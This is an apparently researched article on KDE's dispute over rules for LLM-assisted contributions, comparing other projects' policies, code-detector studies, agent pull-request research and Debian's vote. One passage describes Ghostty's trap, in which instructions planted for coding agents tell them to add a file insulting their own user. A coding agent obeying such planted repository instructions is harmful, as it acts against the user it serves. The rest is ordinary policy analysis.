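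That reply points to a weakness in Graham's proposal. A developer who recognizes a stupid suggestion can easily click "Resolve", but a newcomer might spend an evening following it, or ask the human reviewer about it and use up the time that AI was supposed to save. KDE would probably gain most if experienced developers ran the tools on their own work before asking a colleague for a review. Somebody would still have to decide whether KDE wants the change.

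KDE would also have to decide who runs the AI reviewer. Astals Cid's test rules out proprietary tools only where everyone has to use them, so a private AI review passes. A proprietary service that commented on every merge request would probably fail, because contributors would have to deal with its comments. KDE could instead run a freely available model on its own servers, if somebody was willing to maintain it and pay for it.

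An automatic reviewer would conflict a little with Graham's other views. It would comment on merge requests and write to people who report bugs, both places where Graham wanted people to write for themselves. This might be acceptable if its messages were clearly labelled and limited to short, standard requests.

Neither press account of the draft mentions AI review, so it is unclear whether Graham still wanted it in September. He did write in his post of 23 September that people can use LLMs responsibly to learn a skill, find information they can only describe vaguely, or troubleshoot a problem.

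### The fear of falling behind

Graham's other reason for using AI was competition. In April, he wrote that one highly skilled engineer could probably supervise Claude or Codex, two AI programming agents, for a few months and build a better version of most KDE software, which had taken 20 years to reach its current state. The competitors might include free-software newcomers "less allergic to AI". Their programs might be impossible to maintain, but he thought users would not care, and the developers could generate new ones a few years later.

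He thought the only thing worse than accepting unmaintainable vibe-coded junk would be KDE losing to it. He also worried about being pushed out of his career in his 50s, and about his decisions doing the same to his employees.

One commenter agreed that an engineer could produce an alternative very quickly, but thought KDE's position was safe. KDE has a big community that reports bugs, makes suggestions and fixes security holes. A competitor would need years to persuade people to do the same for its software.

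This is a good reply for Plasma, which has to work on a vast range of computers and is hard to replace without disrupting everything else people do. It is less reassuring for a small image viewer or calculator, which users can replace in a minute.

Graham's remedy also seems inadequate to the danger he described. If one engineer can replace most of KDE's software in a few months, a tool that catches mistakes in merge requests will not save KDE. AI review makes more sense as an answer to the shortage of reviewers, which limits how much work KDE can accept regardless of what its competitors do.

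### The Akademy talk and its "AI-native" desktop

Brucherseifer and Mühlig instead asked what would make people actively choose KDE. Their talk in Graz had three parts, on a lovable desktop, an "AI-native" one and a sovereign one.

They began with their 2003 usability study, which they had carried out for decision-makers considering a move to Linux. According to their programme entry, 60 office workers with no Linux experience tried KDE 3.1. Of these, 87% enjoyed working with it, and 80% estimated that they could reach professional competence within a week. The two speakers concluded that the Linux desktop was not a usability disaster, but that organisations had to configure it carefully, name things honestly and treat the move as a problem of people rather than technology. They thought almost all of this still applied, and that KDE should now aim to be "lovable", not merely usable.

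The 80% figure measures what the office workers expected, which is weaker evidence than testing their competence after a week. The study also cannot support the second part of the talk, because the desktop the office workers liked had no AI in it.

"A desktop that loves you back has to know you," the speakers wrote. They proposed Kadai, a small, encrypted model of the user that would not depend on any one vendor and that the user could move between devices. Plasma would use it to assemble each Activity, a separate workspace for a particular purpose. The result could change with the user, the device and the moment. Someone who does the accounts every Friday might find a spreadsheet, the bank statements and a calculator already laid out, and a different desktop at home that evening.

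The speakers thought Plasma was well suited to this because it already has Activities, widgets and desktop scripting. They wanted a few additions, such as "declarative reconciliation", which would presumably let Kadai describe the intended desktop while Plasma worked out what to change. They also wanted more detailed information about Activities and about what each widget can do. KDE would then be the first desktop to treat AI as infrastructure rather than "a chat box bolted to the side".

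In the last part, the speakers applied the idea of ownership to institutions. They said that EU institutions and member countries were looking for a credible desktop that would not leave them dependent on a foreign supplier. KDE could provide the desktop and connect it with Nextcloud for file sharing and Firefox for browsing. The speakers wanted to discuss who would manage these partnerships, what KDE e.V. would need and what KDE should not try to build. This part does not depend on Kadai, since a ministry could leave a foreign supplier by installing Plasma as it is.

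Graham's draft dealt only with how people make contributions, so it would neither have approved nor prevented Kadai. Even under a total ban on LLM-written code, developers could write Kadai entirely by hand. In the Kate example, an LLM wrote the expert's fix, but the fix adds no AI to Kate.

Some press coverage made it easy to confuse AI features with AI-written code. The day before the talk, Pixel Magazine criticized Kadai and then mentioned Trinity, a desktop that split off from KDE 3 and whose contributors were experimenting with AI-generated code.

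### Objections to Kadai

Pixel Magazine had three main complaints. Kadai would need a lot of personal data, even if it encrypted that data. A desktop that decides what to show at each moment resembles what many people want to escape when they leave Windows or macOS for Linux. And after years of AI features everywhere, not everyone would welcome another. The magazine also reported that David Gerard, a writer critical of AI, had pointed out similarities between Kadai and the Resonant Computing Manifesto, a much-discussed 2025 document about computing that adapts to its user.

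Encryption addresses only part of the privacy complaint. It can protect the model if somebody steals the laptop, but Plasma has to read the model to use it. Likewise, vendor independence prevents one company from controlling the model, but it doesn't help users understand why their desktop has changed.

A changing desktop also fits badly with the first part of the talk. Offices that switch to new software have to train their staff and answer their questions, and both are easier if everyone sees the same screen. An employee who has just learned where everything is may dislike it when Plasma rearranges the desktop. An office could perhaps lock the layout, but would then lose much of what Kadai is supposed to offer.

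The speakers presented Kadai as a proposal, and Belfiore (2026) reported in *KDE fête ses 30 ans et présente un bureau Linux sur mesure*, the day after the talk, that nothing was official. Graham later said the idea did not reflect KDE's direction. He could not bind KDE to that position, but his view matters because Kadai needs changes to Plasma, and he is one of Plasma's most active developers.

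Graham had heard that the talk met a chilly reception, but at least one person in the audience liked part of it. In a post that Planet KDE (2026) carried on 21 September, a developer who works on KMail, KDE's email program, praised the idea that office workers should feel they have gained something by switching. The idea fitted KDE's newly adopted goal of improving its software for businesses and other organisations. The developer wondered how anyone could make KMail lovable, and did not mention AI in describing the talk. So the audience may have been unenthusiastic about Kadai but liked the speakers' broader aim.

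A partial search of public sources found no reply from Brucherseifer or Mühlig to Graham or to their other critics.

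## Can a rule on LLM use be enforced, and would it spare reviewers?

In the April forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*, the opponent who thought a ban would only encourage people to lie argued that a skilled user's LLM code is "100% indistinguishable from hand-written code". A supporter of a ban replied that KDE already relies on good faith for rules that are even harder to check. For example, KDE cannot accept code that a contributor wrote on an employer's time and does not own, but reviewers can't tell from a merge request whether that is the case.

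The opponent asked where KDE had written this rule down. As far as they knew, it never had, because nobody could enforce it. Another participant thought any free-software project has such a rule, written or not. Somebody else pointed out that KDE, like many projects, expects contributors to vouch for their right to submit code, and that nobody wants to drop this requirement just because a person could break that promise without KDE finding out.

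The reply refutes the claim that a rule is useless unless KDE can check it. But an employer who owns some code has a reason to look for it and can demand its removal years later, so a contributor who lies about ownership takes a real risk. Hardly anyone has a reason to search KDE's history for a three-line fix that an LLM suggested, so a ban on LLMs would depend much more on contributors' honesty than a rule about ownership does.

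The evidence that contributors would follow a rule out of conscience is mixed. Wang Gary kept AI tools out of his KDE work before any rule required it, and Jin Liu volunteered that Copilot had played a part in most of his. In the Linux kernel, however, some contributors deliberately left out a one-line tag, which is a much smaller demand than giving up AI tools altogether.

One supporter of the ban did not mind if it made people lie. He wanted them to be ashamed of using generative AI, and he expected many to give themselves away because enthusiasts like to talk about their tools. The *LLM usage policy* of Hare, a programming language, works roughly like this, and anyone who knowingly uses generative AI to contribute can be excluded from the community. Such a rule catches people who talk about using AI and stops those who would not lie about it, which may be all that Hare's developers expect.

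The same supporter thought KDE could make a ban enforceable by wording it like QEMU's, under which reviewers decline anything they *believe* includes AI-generated content. Maintainers could then act without proof, but contributors couldn't prove they wrote the code themselves, so a lot would depend on how often the maintainers were right.

### How well software can detect LLM-written code

A detector could in principle replace the maintainer's hunch. In one of the most careful recent tests, *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector and tried it on files that an AI had written entirely, in part, or only in scattered lines.

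They took a small language model for code and trained one version of it on machine-written files and another on human-written ones. For every token (a word or fragment of code), the detector compares how likely each version considers it, given what came before:

score = log P(token, AI version) − log P(token, human version)

A positive score means the token looks more like machine-written code. The subtraction matters because some code is predictable whoever writes it, and both versions will predict it well. A further step combines the scores for blocks of 8 or 16 lines and then for the whole file.

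The researchers tested the detector on 11,773 files with AI involvement and 2,541 without. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of the human files. It then caught about 48% of the AI-involved files, averaged over six kinds of involvement. It did far worse on files that people and AI had written together, catching 11 or 12% of those where AI accounted for less than a fifth of the lines.

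KDE's merge requests mostly resemble the second case. The fix for Kate adds three lines to an existing file, and an LLM that has read the rest of the file will imitate its names and layout. A KDE detector could look at the changed lines alone, but it would then have very little code to analyze.

Contributors could also make detection harder. When Xu and colleagues left comments out of the scoring, the simpler version of their detector caught 21% of the files instead of 47%. A contributor who deletes the LLM's wordy comments before submitting would presumably often escape detection, and a careful one might delete them anyway.

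The detector was better at avoiding false positives. The researchers ran it on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few people used AI to write code. It wrongly flagged between 0.55 and 0.81% of them, depending on the version, and no more than 0.7% of the files in C++, the main language of KDE's programs. But when the researchers used it to mark individual lines, it wrongly marked 17% of them, so a maintainer trying to show a contributor which lines looked AI-generated would often point to lines the contributor had written.

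Even these figures are probably too high. Xu and colleagues call theirs an upper bound because they used few models and prompts to make the AI files. On another team's collection of jointly written files, the best version of their detector caught only 19%. *AICD Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for testing detectors mostly on the kind of code they were trained on, and for leaving out unfamiliar models, unfamiliar languages and people trying to hide their LLM use.

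Detectors may also be getting less effective. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that the amount of code that detectors flag as LLM-generated is falling in active repositories. Either developers are using LLMs less, which would be surprising, or the detectors recognise less of what the models write.

### Illustration: a detector and 200 merge requests

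Suppose KDE receives 200 merge requests, 40 of them written by an LLM, and has a detector that catches 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and the 90% detection rate is much better than anything Xu and colleagues achieved at a low rate of false alarms.

The detector correctly flags 36 of the 40. It also flags 8 of the 160 that people wrote by hand, an error rate of 5%. KDE therefore makes 44 accusations, and 8 of them, about one in five, are false. That share is much higher than 5% because the handwritten group is four times as large as the other.

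The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The last two rows use rates close to those that Xu and colleagues measured.

| Assumptions | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 LLM-written; detector catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 36 | 4 | 8 | about 1 in 5 |
| 10 LLM-written; same detector | 9 | 1 | 9 or 10 | about half |
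| 40 LLM-written; detector catches 48%, wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 21 | 1 or 2 | about 1 in 13 |
| 40 with a few LLM-written lines; detector catches 12%, wrongly flags 1% | 5 | 35 | 1 or 2 | about 1 in 4 |

The second row shows a problem with a ban. If the ban works and most people stop using LLMs, the detector has fewer LLM-written merge requests to find but just as many human-written ones to misjudge, so a larger share of those it flags will be false positives. The last two rows also overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers measured errors per file and a merge request may change several. If a merge request changes ten files and the errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per file becomes nearly 10% for the whole merge request.

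Under a ban, each of those eight innocent people has to persuade a stranger that they did not use an LLM. Petridis's policy for GNOME would put them in this position, because contributors might have to prove that their code complies. Some could show earlier versions of their work, but a newcomer who is told that their first contribution looks machine-made may simply leave. A maintainer could treat the detector's result as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof, but that takes time.

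A rule that contributors must understand their changes does not need the detector. The eight innocent people and the expert in the Kate example can explain their changes, but the newcomer cannot.

The newcomer could still have an LLM answer the maintainer's questions, as Zahorodnii warned in 2025, and today's models would often answer them well. The maintainer could insist on a call, but few volunteers would want to spend their evenings questioning contributors. More importantly, a maintainer who knows enough about a change to ask a revealing question has already done much of the review that the rule was meant to spare them.

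### Pull requests from AI agents

Much of the evidence about reviewing AI code comes from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, where merge requests are called pull requests. Researchers studying GitHub have concentrated on changes by coding agents because agents usually leave a visible trace. They cannot count experts who used a chatbot without saying so.

Many of the studies draw on a dataset called AIDev, which according to *VeeReview* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. One study described in that paper found that maintainers rejected 46% of the agents' pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several others, including a finding that maintainers accepted agents' work less often than people's in popular repositories. Maintainers also merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same developers had written by hand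 for the same projects, which largely rules out the explanation that worse programmers use agents.

In one set of rejected pull requests that researchers examined by hand, the most common problems were duplicates, failing builds or tests, and reviewers abandoning the review. In another study, maintainers closed most rejected pull requests without commenting on any line of the code. Many maintainers therefore already do what Graham's first draft would have allowed KDE's maintainers to do. Official permission might have spared KDE's maintainers some guilt and a few arguments.

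*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 40,214 pull requests on 64 features, such as properties of the change, the review and the submitter. The submitter's attributes best predicted whether maintainers merged a change, for agents' work as well as people's. This may be because known contributors write better code or because maintainers trust them more, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

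Agents do better on benchmarks than in maintainers' reviews. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review agents' solutions to real programming problems. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would not have merged roughly half of those that had passed the automated tests. The agents dated from between mid-2024 and late 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, so current ones would probably do better. Still, the result explains why reviewers cannot rely on automated tests alone when deciding what to merge.

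How much work the agents cause is less clear. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that developers merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less. In 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had told the agent to make it, compared with about 22% for human pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the human level of about 14%.

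That fall suggests that developers tried trusting the agents and then changed their minds. The researchers warn, however, that some of their findings reverse under different but equally reasonable choices, such as whether to count the person who started the agent as a reviewer or as the author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found shorter times to merge, but found most of the differences between agents and people negligible.

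None of this contradicts the KDE maintainers who complained of exhaustion. Time to merge measures calendar time, not the hours reviewers spent reading. It also leaves out unmerged pull requests, including slop that a maintainer spent an evening reviewing and then closed. Many of the agents on GitHub are also used by a project's own developers, while KDE's trouble comes largely from people its maintainers do not know.

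### Whether AI speeds up experienced developers

A ban is easier to obey if people lose little by it, and in early 2025 they seemed to lose nothing. In a METR trial at the time, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Opponents of LLMs still cite the result, but the trial tested tools that are now almost two years old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. It paid 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, to work on more than 800 tasks in their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance and recorded how long each one took, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error included no difference and a slight slowdown.

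METR did not trust these figures because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30 and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger.

Workers' own estimates are larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR suspected that some were exaggerating, and its own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed before, gave the lowest estimates. The research is also hard to combine. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes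 across the studies they reviewed, while a typical study used about five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that no simple answer applies everywhere.

The trouble METR had with its trial may be more useful to KDE than the percentages. METR paid developers $50 an hour and asked them to do without AI on only half of their tasks, but many still wouldn't. KDE's volunteers are unpaid and would have to do without it on every task. Some would comply out of loyalty, but others would leave or keep quiet about what they use. Any time authors save by using AI doesn't help reviewers, who receive the next merge request sooner.

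### QGIS: trusting core developers first

A partial search of public sources found no study that measured reviewers' workload before and after a project adopted a rule on LLMs. Developers have mostly published arguments and accounts of their experience, and some of the most candid come from QGIS, a free program for making maps and analysing geographic data.

QGIS already had a "human in the loop" policy when Nyall Dawson, one of its developers, proposed a stricter rule on 31 March. In *Floating an idea*, Dawson (2026) proposed banning AI-assisted contributions from everyone except core developers. He set aside environmental and social questions and based his argument on his own tests of the tools, which he still found unreliable. He wrote that they could save time, but only for someone who understood the whole program and not just the part they had given to the AI. Mistakes could be serious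 because people use QGIS in projects where lives may be at risk.

Dawson admitted that the rule was imperfect, but he could think of no other practical way to separate AI code that somebody had critically assessed from code that somebody had slopped together. He said that expecting the overworked reviewers to do it would be "a ridiculously huge burden". A rule based on understanding would put that burden on them, so he wanted to settle the matter before the review by looking at who had sent the change.

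Another reviewer in *Floating an idea* reported digging into a single pull request for about an hour before realising that there was probably a better solution. The reviewer said that a friendly newcomer who relied on AI for a first contribution was offering reviewers "a poisoned gift". The hour is one person's estimate for one change, but most of the large studies provide even less information about the burden on reviewers.

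Buira (2026) opposed the ban in the same thread, although he did not think AI contributions were good. He compared it to the prohibition of alcohol and argued that people would keep using the tools but stop saying so, leaving reviewers to spend their time "chasing the liars". He added that labelling AI-generated code would make it much easier to find if it ever became a legal problem. He also feared that reviewers would mistake real newcomers for machines, which he said had already happened with the project's "Slop" label.

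Stefanos Natsis, whom Buira was answering, conceded that nobody could enforce the ban. He didn't mind if someone secretly used AI, as long as the code was good. He still expected the ban to reduce bad submissions, because newcomers would have to put in more effort. QGIS already had a queue of about 100 pull requests. He suggested that contributors might earn the right to use AI after, say, 50 merged changes.

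Natsis and Buira guessed differently about how newcomers would respond to a rule. Those who don't know that slop is unwelcome may well stop once there is a rule against it, but those who want a contribution to show employers may hide their AI use instead. A project that adopts such a rule will get both kinds, and nobody has published how common each is. Buira wanted to wait a year to see how total bans had worked out elsewhere.

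Labels needed their own rules. Kuhn (2026) agreed that careless AI submissions were offensive, but said that ticking a box marked "I used AI" did not prove carelessness. He had seen people tick it because Copilot had suggested a commit message. He wanted reviewers to give contributors the benefit of the doubt. If ticking the box honestly gets a contributor labelled "Slop", others won't tick the box.

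By June, Dawson had changed his approach. In *Tightening AI submission policy?* (Dawson, 2026), he proposed that QGIS borrow the rules of GDAL, a library for reading geographic data, and a clause from the game engine Godot about submitting only what one fully understands. GDAL's contributors may use LLMs as better autocompletion, or for mechanical changes that an ordinary program could also make. A person must be the main author, agents may not submit anything, and contributors must label what an LLM wrote.

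Under these rules Liu could probably keep Copilot, but the expert who asked an LLM for the Kate fix could not submit it. GDAL also has a neat way to handle unlabelled work. It treats long-windedness as a sign of an LLM, and its maintainers may ignore or close unlabelled submissions that are too wordy without having to prove anything about the author. A naturally verbose person might suffer, but they could shorten the text and try again, whereas someone wrongly accused by a detector has no such remedy.

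Dawson hoped the rule would not stop people from asking a chatbot technical questions, since he found search engines nearly useless by 2026. Troxel (2026) suggested that the rule should cover only LLM-generated text that reaches the project, not what people do before they submit. That would make the rule narrower and easier to follow. KDE would at least not have to forbid what people do on their own computers when it leaves no trace in the result.

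One clever idea was a trap for people who don't read what they submit. In a message that Tim (2026) quoted in the June thread, Ludovico Toscano said the terminal program Ghostty has instructions for coding agents to add a file with a sentence insulting their user. People who read their own changes will notice the file and delete it, and anyone who submits it gets banned. The trap tests whether senders looked at the code, regardless of who wrote it, so it leads to almost no false accusations. But it stops working once people hear about it or their agents start refusing to add the file.

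### LibreOffice: asking first

LibreOffice's developers combined several of these ideas in the policy that Saunders announced on 24 November. Contributors must get permission before they use an LLM, disclose it in the commit, and be able to explain every changed line in their own words. They may not use an LLM for commit messages, comments, bug reports or messages to other people, or for any work on some parts of the code.

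The ban on LLM-written messages matches Graham's draft, and the demand for an explanation is close to it. The disclosure requirement contradicts the draft, which rejected the tag. The reported draft has no equivalent of the permission requirement, which is probably the most useful clause for reviewers. A maintainer can refuse a stranger in one sentence, before there is any code to read. If a merge request shows obvious signs of LLM use and nobody gave permission, the maintainer can close it without deciding whether its author understands it.

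Requiring permission adds work because someone has to answer the requests. A dishonest contributor won't ask, so the requirement does nothing about well-hidden LLM code. But it gives honest beginners a reason to talk to the developers first, and a maintainer may learn more from a short conversation than from the finished code.

Saunders did not promise that the policy would keep AI out. LibreOffice depends on other projects' software, including compilers, that already contains AI-assisted code, and more and more security reports involve LLMs. He wrote that refusing to acknowledge such reports would not help users. He also mentioned that some projects had closed public contributions while they worked out what to do, and linked to discussions at the note-taking program Joplin and the proof checker Lean. LibreOffice hoped never to do the same. Closing public contributions is the one rule here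 that is easy to enforce, but a community like KDE would lose the newcomers who become its next reviewers.

The policy was eleven days old on 5 December. Saunders gave no figures on reviewers' work from before it, so it will be hard to tell later how much the policy helped. Before KDE adopts any rule, it could avoid this problem by recording how many merge requests from newcomers its maintainers close and how long people wait for a first review.

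### curl: better reports and more work

The best numbers come from curl, although they cover reports of security flaws and not code. The project paid rewards for such reports for years, but its developers ended the rewards on 1 February 2026 after people sent in more and more AI slop. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the low-quality reports at the FOSDEM conference, but also said that AI tools could find flaws that other tools had missed.

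By April the slop had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15 or 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability, a share equal to or slightly higher than before the AI boom. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters used AI, and Stenberg didn't care which tool they used. Developers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and Python, told him they saw the same trend.

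Ending payments for reports probably helped reduce the slop, but the models were also improving quickly that winter, and curl changed the site where it took reports. KDE could not copy the measure in any case, because it does not pay strangers for merge requests.

The improvement did not ease the maintainers' workload. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at four or five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day. Most were long and detailed. He was working more than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, which can be discarded after a few minutes, because maintainers have to understand the problem, test it and fix it.

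Plausible reports can also be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice. Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 AI findings and confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

The developers tried a cruder rule in July and accepted no vulnerability reports all month. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly their best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed pull requests that had been waiting, returned to neglected code and took some holidays. The number of open issues and pull requests grew, but they brought it back to normal afterwards. This is the clearest account of a rule that spared reviewers, and it applied to all vulnerability reports, regardless of who or what had written them.

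In the autumn Stenberg wrote that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded again. Since 26 October, curl has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help, even though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Stenberg also asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining in a few sentences what is wrong and what harm it can do. He says anyone who cannot do this has "homework to do". The request resembles Graham's ban on LLM-written descriptions, and it is useful because a maintainer can judge the result in less than a minute.

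A rule against slop, such as Graham's, would let KDE's maintainers reject bad merge requests sooner, but a large number of good ones could still exhaust them. KDE has more freedom than curl to refuse contributions. If curl ignores a real vulnerability, another organisation can register it anyway, whereas nobody can make a KDE maintainer accept a new feature. But if strangers with LLMs found and correctly fixed hundreds of crashes, and could explain every line, the draft would let all of those fixes into the queue. A ban that people obeyed would keep the fixes out, and Plasma's users would have to live with the crashes until somebody found time to fix them by hand.

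## Who should decide, and how openly?

Any rule on LLMs will have drawbacks for KDE's reviewers or its users. Both groups wanted a say in September, although the users don't review code.

Graham stressed that difference by pointing out that outsiders had started both the quarrel and the petition. His point implies that the people who do KDE's work should settle its rules. Some fierce critics of LLMs take a similar view. Emmanuele Bassi, a GNOME developer who says the technology "should be shot into the Sun", complains in *Exit Music for a Film* (Bassi, 2026) that large public discussions attract people with "barely any skin in the game".

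Reviewers have a good reason to want the final say, because they spend their evenings reviewing whatever kinds of contributions KDE accepts, while someone can sign a petition for a ban without giving up anything.

### The claims of users, donors and translators

The passages of the petition that Wallen quotes list what KDE should ban, but they don't explain why the signatories should have a say. KDE's users have a stake because they run its code every day and most of them can't check it. Some had described that stake on KDE's forum before the petition existed. "Do you seriously accept AI-generated code into KDE software?" one asked in November 2025, in the comments on *This Week in Plasma*. In *Will Kwin include Claude LLM generated code?*, another wrote that background code especially "should be trustworthy".

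Donors can at least stop giving, but that is a clumsy way to influence a rule because KDE e.V. may not learn why they stopped, and the contributors will already have decided.

Translators have a better claim than either group, because they do some of the work. Suppose KDE considered letting people use an LLM to draft the Welsh translation of Plasma. Few Plasma developers could judge the result, and the Welsh translators would have to correct it. Under Graham's principle that the people who do the work should decide, this decision belongs to the translators. Applied consistently, the principle gives a say to many people who have never written code for KDE.

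Who should have the most say also depends on the clause. Reviewers suffer most from LLM-written replies to their questions, so they should have the most influence over the rule on those replies. A user who wants to avoid LLM-written software has about as much at stake in the disclosure rule as a maintainer does. That gives users a strong claim to a hearing and a public explanation, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to a vote, since KDE can't tell whom a few thousand signatures represent.

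### Who signed, and who objected

Graham recognised one name on the petition, but he did not say how many signatures he had checked. He would recognise Plasma developers more easily than translators or documentation writers, so his count is better evidence about programmers than about contributors in general. Some contributors who wanted a ban may also have preferred not to say so publicly during a quarrel.

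Wallen's article calls KDE for People "a new community of KDE", which could give a different impression. Graham was in a better position to know whether its founder belonged to KDE, though he did not name the person. The petition therefore looks like an outside campaign with little open support from KDE's developers.

LLM critics within KDE include Lahtinen, Ernst, Krita's maintainer Rempt and the KDE Eco initiative. Several of these people have done a great deal of KDE's work, so nobody can claim that only outsiders want a ban.

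This doesn't refute Graham, who was complaining about the people who derailed the discussion. Lahtinen disliked LLMs but spent months writing guidelines that allowed them. Someone like him might have found the September draft too lenient and still helped to improve it.

GitLab comments appear under account names, so while the thread was public, a reader could have compared the objectors with the people in KDE's commit history. In about an hour, this would have tested Graham's description, "mostly outside of KDE", against Goodtech's, "many contributors". Now that the thread is hidden, only people with access to it can make the comparison.

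KDE has never counted how many of its contributors want a ban. People disagree on the mailing lists and the forum, and those who post about AI are probably more opinionated than those who don't.

### What KDE gained from an open discussion, and lost by hiding it

Graham posted the second draft in public, so contributors without developer accounts could comment on it and journalists could report its terms. But two strangers were also able to use the page to fight.

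KDE's earlier discussions suggest that openness alone did not cause the backlash. Lahtinen's wiki page and Graham's first draft both went to public mailing lists without causing an uproar, while few people outside KDE were paying attention.

Locking the comments was a moderate response. Everyone could still read the draft, KDE's developers could still improve it, and somebody could have collected other contributors' comments by email or on the forum.

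Hiding the page did more harm. Maintainers lost a text they might have borrowed for their own projects, and people who had made useful comments lost their work. The removal also skewed the public debate. KDE had already taken the draft down when Wallen linked to both it and the petition on 25 September, so his readers could read and sign the demands for a ban but could not see how strict Graham's rules would have been.

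KDE had a reason to hide the page, since the press was sending people to the quarrel. But it could have hidden the quarrel and published the draft separately, on the wiki or on a blog with comments closed. Graham could still publish it that way.

In its table of projects, Goodtech described KDE's debate as moving behind closed doors. It also reported that KDE was considering limiting the next discussion to maintainers. If KDE did so, the maintainers would probably agree on a text more quickly. But they would then have to present a finished rule to translators, newer contributors and users who had never seen the arguments for it, which might only delay the outcry.

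### Graham's own advice from August

Six weeks before the dispute, Graham gave KDE some advice about conflict in *Keep your community afloat with the right defense tokens* (Nate, 2026). He compared the ways people can respond to unexpected criticism to the ways a spaceship can respond to an attack in a Star Wars board game.

He thought hitting back, which the game calls "Salvo", was the worst response. It hurts the critic without undoing any damage, and the conflict grows as other people take sides. "Redirect", which he compared to shifting the blame, only moves the damage around. He preferred to prevent conflicts by being considerate, spot approaching ones early, repair what went wrong, and keep any remaining conflict among the people involved, so that it didn't reach the whole organisation "or heaven forbid" the media. He also told readers to accept valid criticism and let others have the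 last word.

By this standard, his handling of September was mixed. He posted the second draft when people online were already angry about KDE and AI, which is hard to reconcile with noticing conflicts early. When readers objected, he apologised and corrected his post, which is close to what he had recommended. In his summary, he blamed people who were mostly outside KDE. That is nearer to "Redirect", although it may also be true.

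His advice suits a disagreement between two colleagues better than a dispute over a rule. If one developer insults another, nobody else needs to know, and the two have a relationship worth repairing. A rule on LLMs affects everyone who contributes, so keeping the argument among a few people means deciding without the rest. Strangers on GitLab also have no relationship with KDE to protect. His advice to accept valid criticism also depends on hearing it, which is harder when the page is hidden.

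### Debian's vote

Debian's developers put the question to a formal vote in August 2026. In February, Lucas Nussbaum (2026) had circulated for comment a draft that would have allowed AI-assisted contributions. In July, Matthias Geiger proposed writing a ban into the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its basic commitments. Other developers wrote alternatives, and the ballot also included a version of Nussbaum's text. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives all eight options in full.

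| Option | What it would do | Voters who ranked it above "None of the above" | Below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban via the Social Contract | Forbid all contributions made with LLM help | 144 | 257 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Require contributors to understand their work and ask them to disclose significant AI use | 267 | 139 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Ask everyone to avoid LLMs; require disclosure and human-written messages | 176 | 230 |
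| 4. Accept for Debian-specific work | Require contributors to understand and explain their work, and ask them to mark AI help | 259 | 146 |
| 5. Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI; keep the usual standards and make disclosure voluntary | 281 | 126 |
| 6. Cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI where practical, without forbidding it | 276 | 133 |
| 7. Created by humans | Forbid AI output in contributions but allow AI for research and analysis | 213 | 192 |
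| 8. Climate statement | Condemn LLM use as destructive to the climate and encourage people to avoid it | 225 | 176 |

Voters ranked the options, and the count compared them in pairs. Option 5 won because it beat every other option. Its closest contest was with option 2, which it beat by 203 votes to 148. Geiger's ban needed three supporters for every opponent because it would have changed the Social Contract, but it did not reach even a simple majority.

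Option 7 shows how much a vote's outcome depends on the options offered. More voters ranked this ban on AI output above "None of the above" than below it, so Debian would have adopted it if it had been the only proposal and people had voted the same way. But 251 voters preferred option 5 to it, while only 139 preferred it to option 5. Graham offered KDE a single draft, so even wide agreement that it was better than nothing would not have shown that contributors liked it best.

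According to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026), 425 people voted, about 41% of the 1,045 who could. An option needed at least 49 people to rank it above "None of the above", because Debian sets its quorum at 1.5 times the square root of the number of developers, here about 48.5. A volunteer project could hardly demand much more, since many members are inactive or busy, but a quorum this low also lets a small group decide for everyone.

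Anyone could read Debian's proposals and see who was behind them, but only developers could vote, and their ballots were secret. Opponents also helped get each other's proposals onto the ballot. Andreas Tille, for example, seconded both Nussbaum's permissive option and the climate statement.

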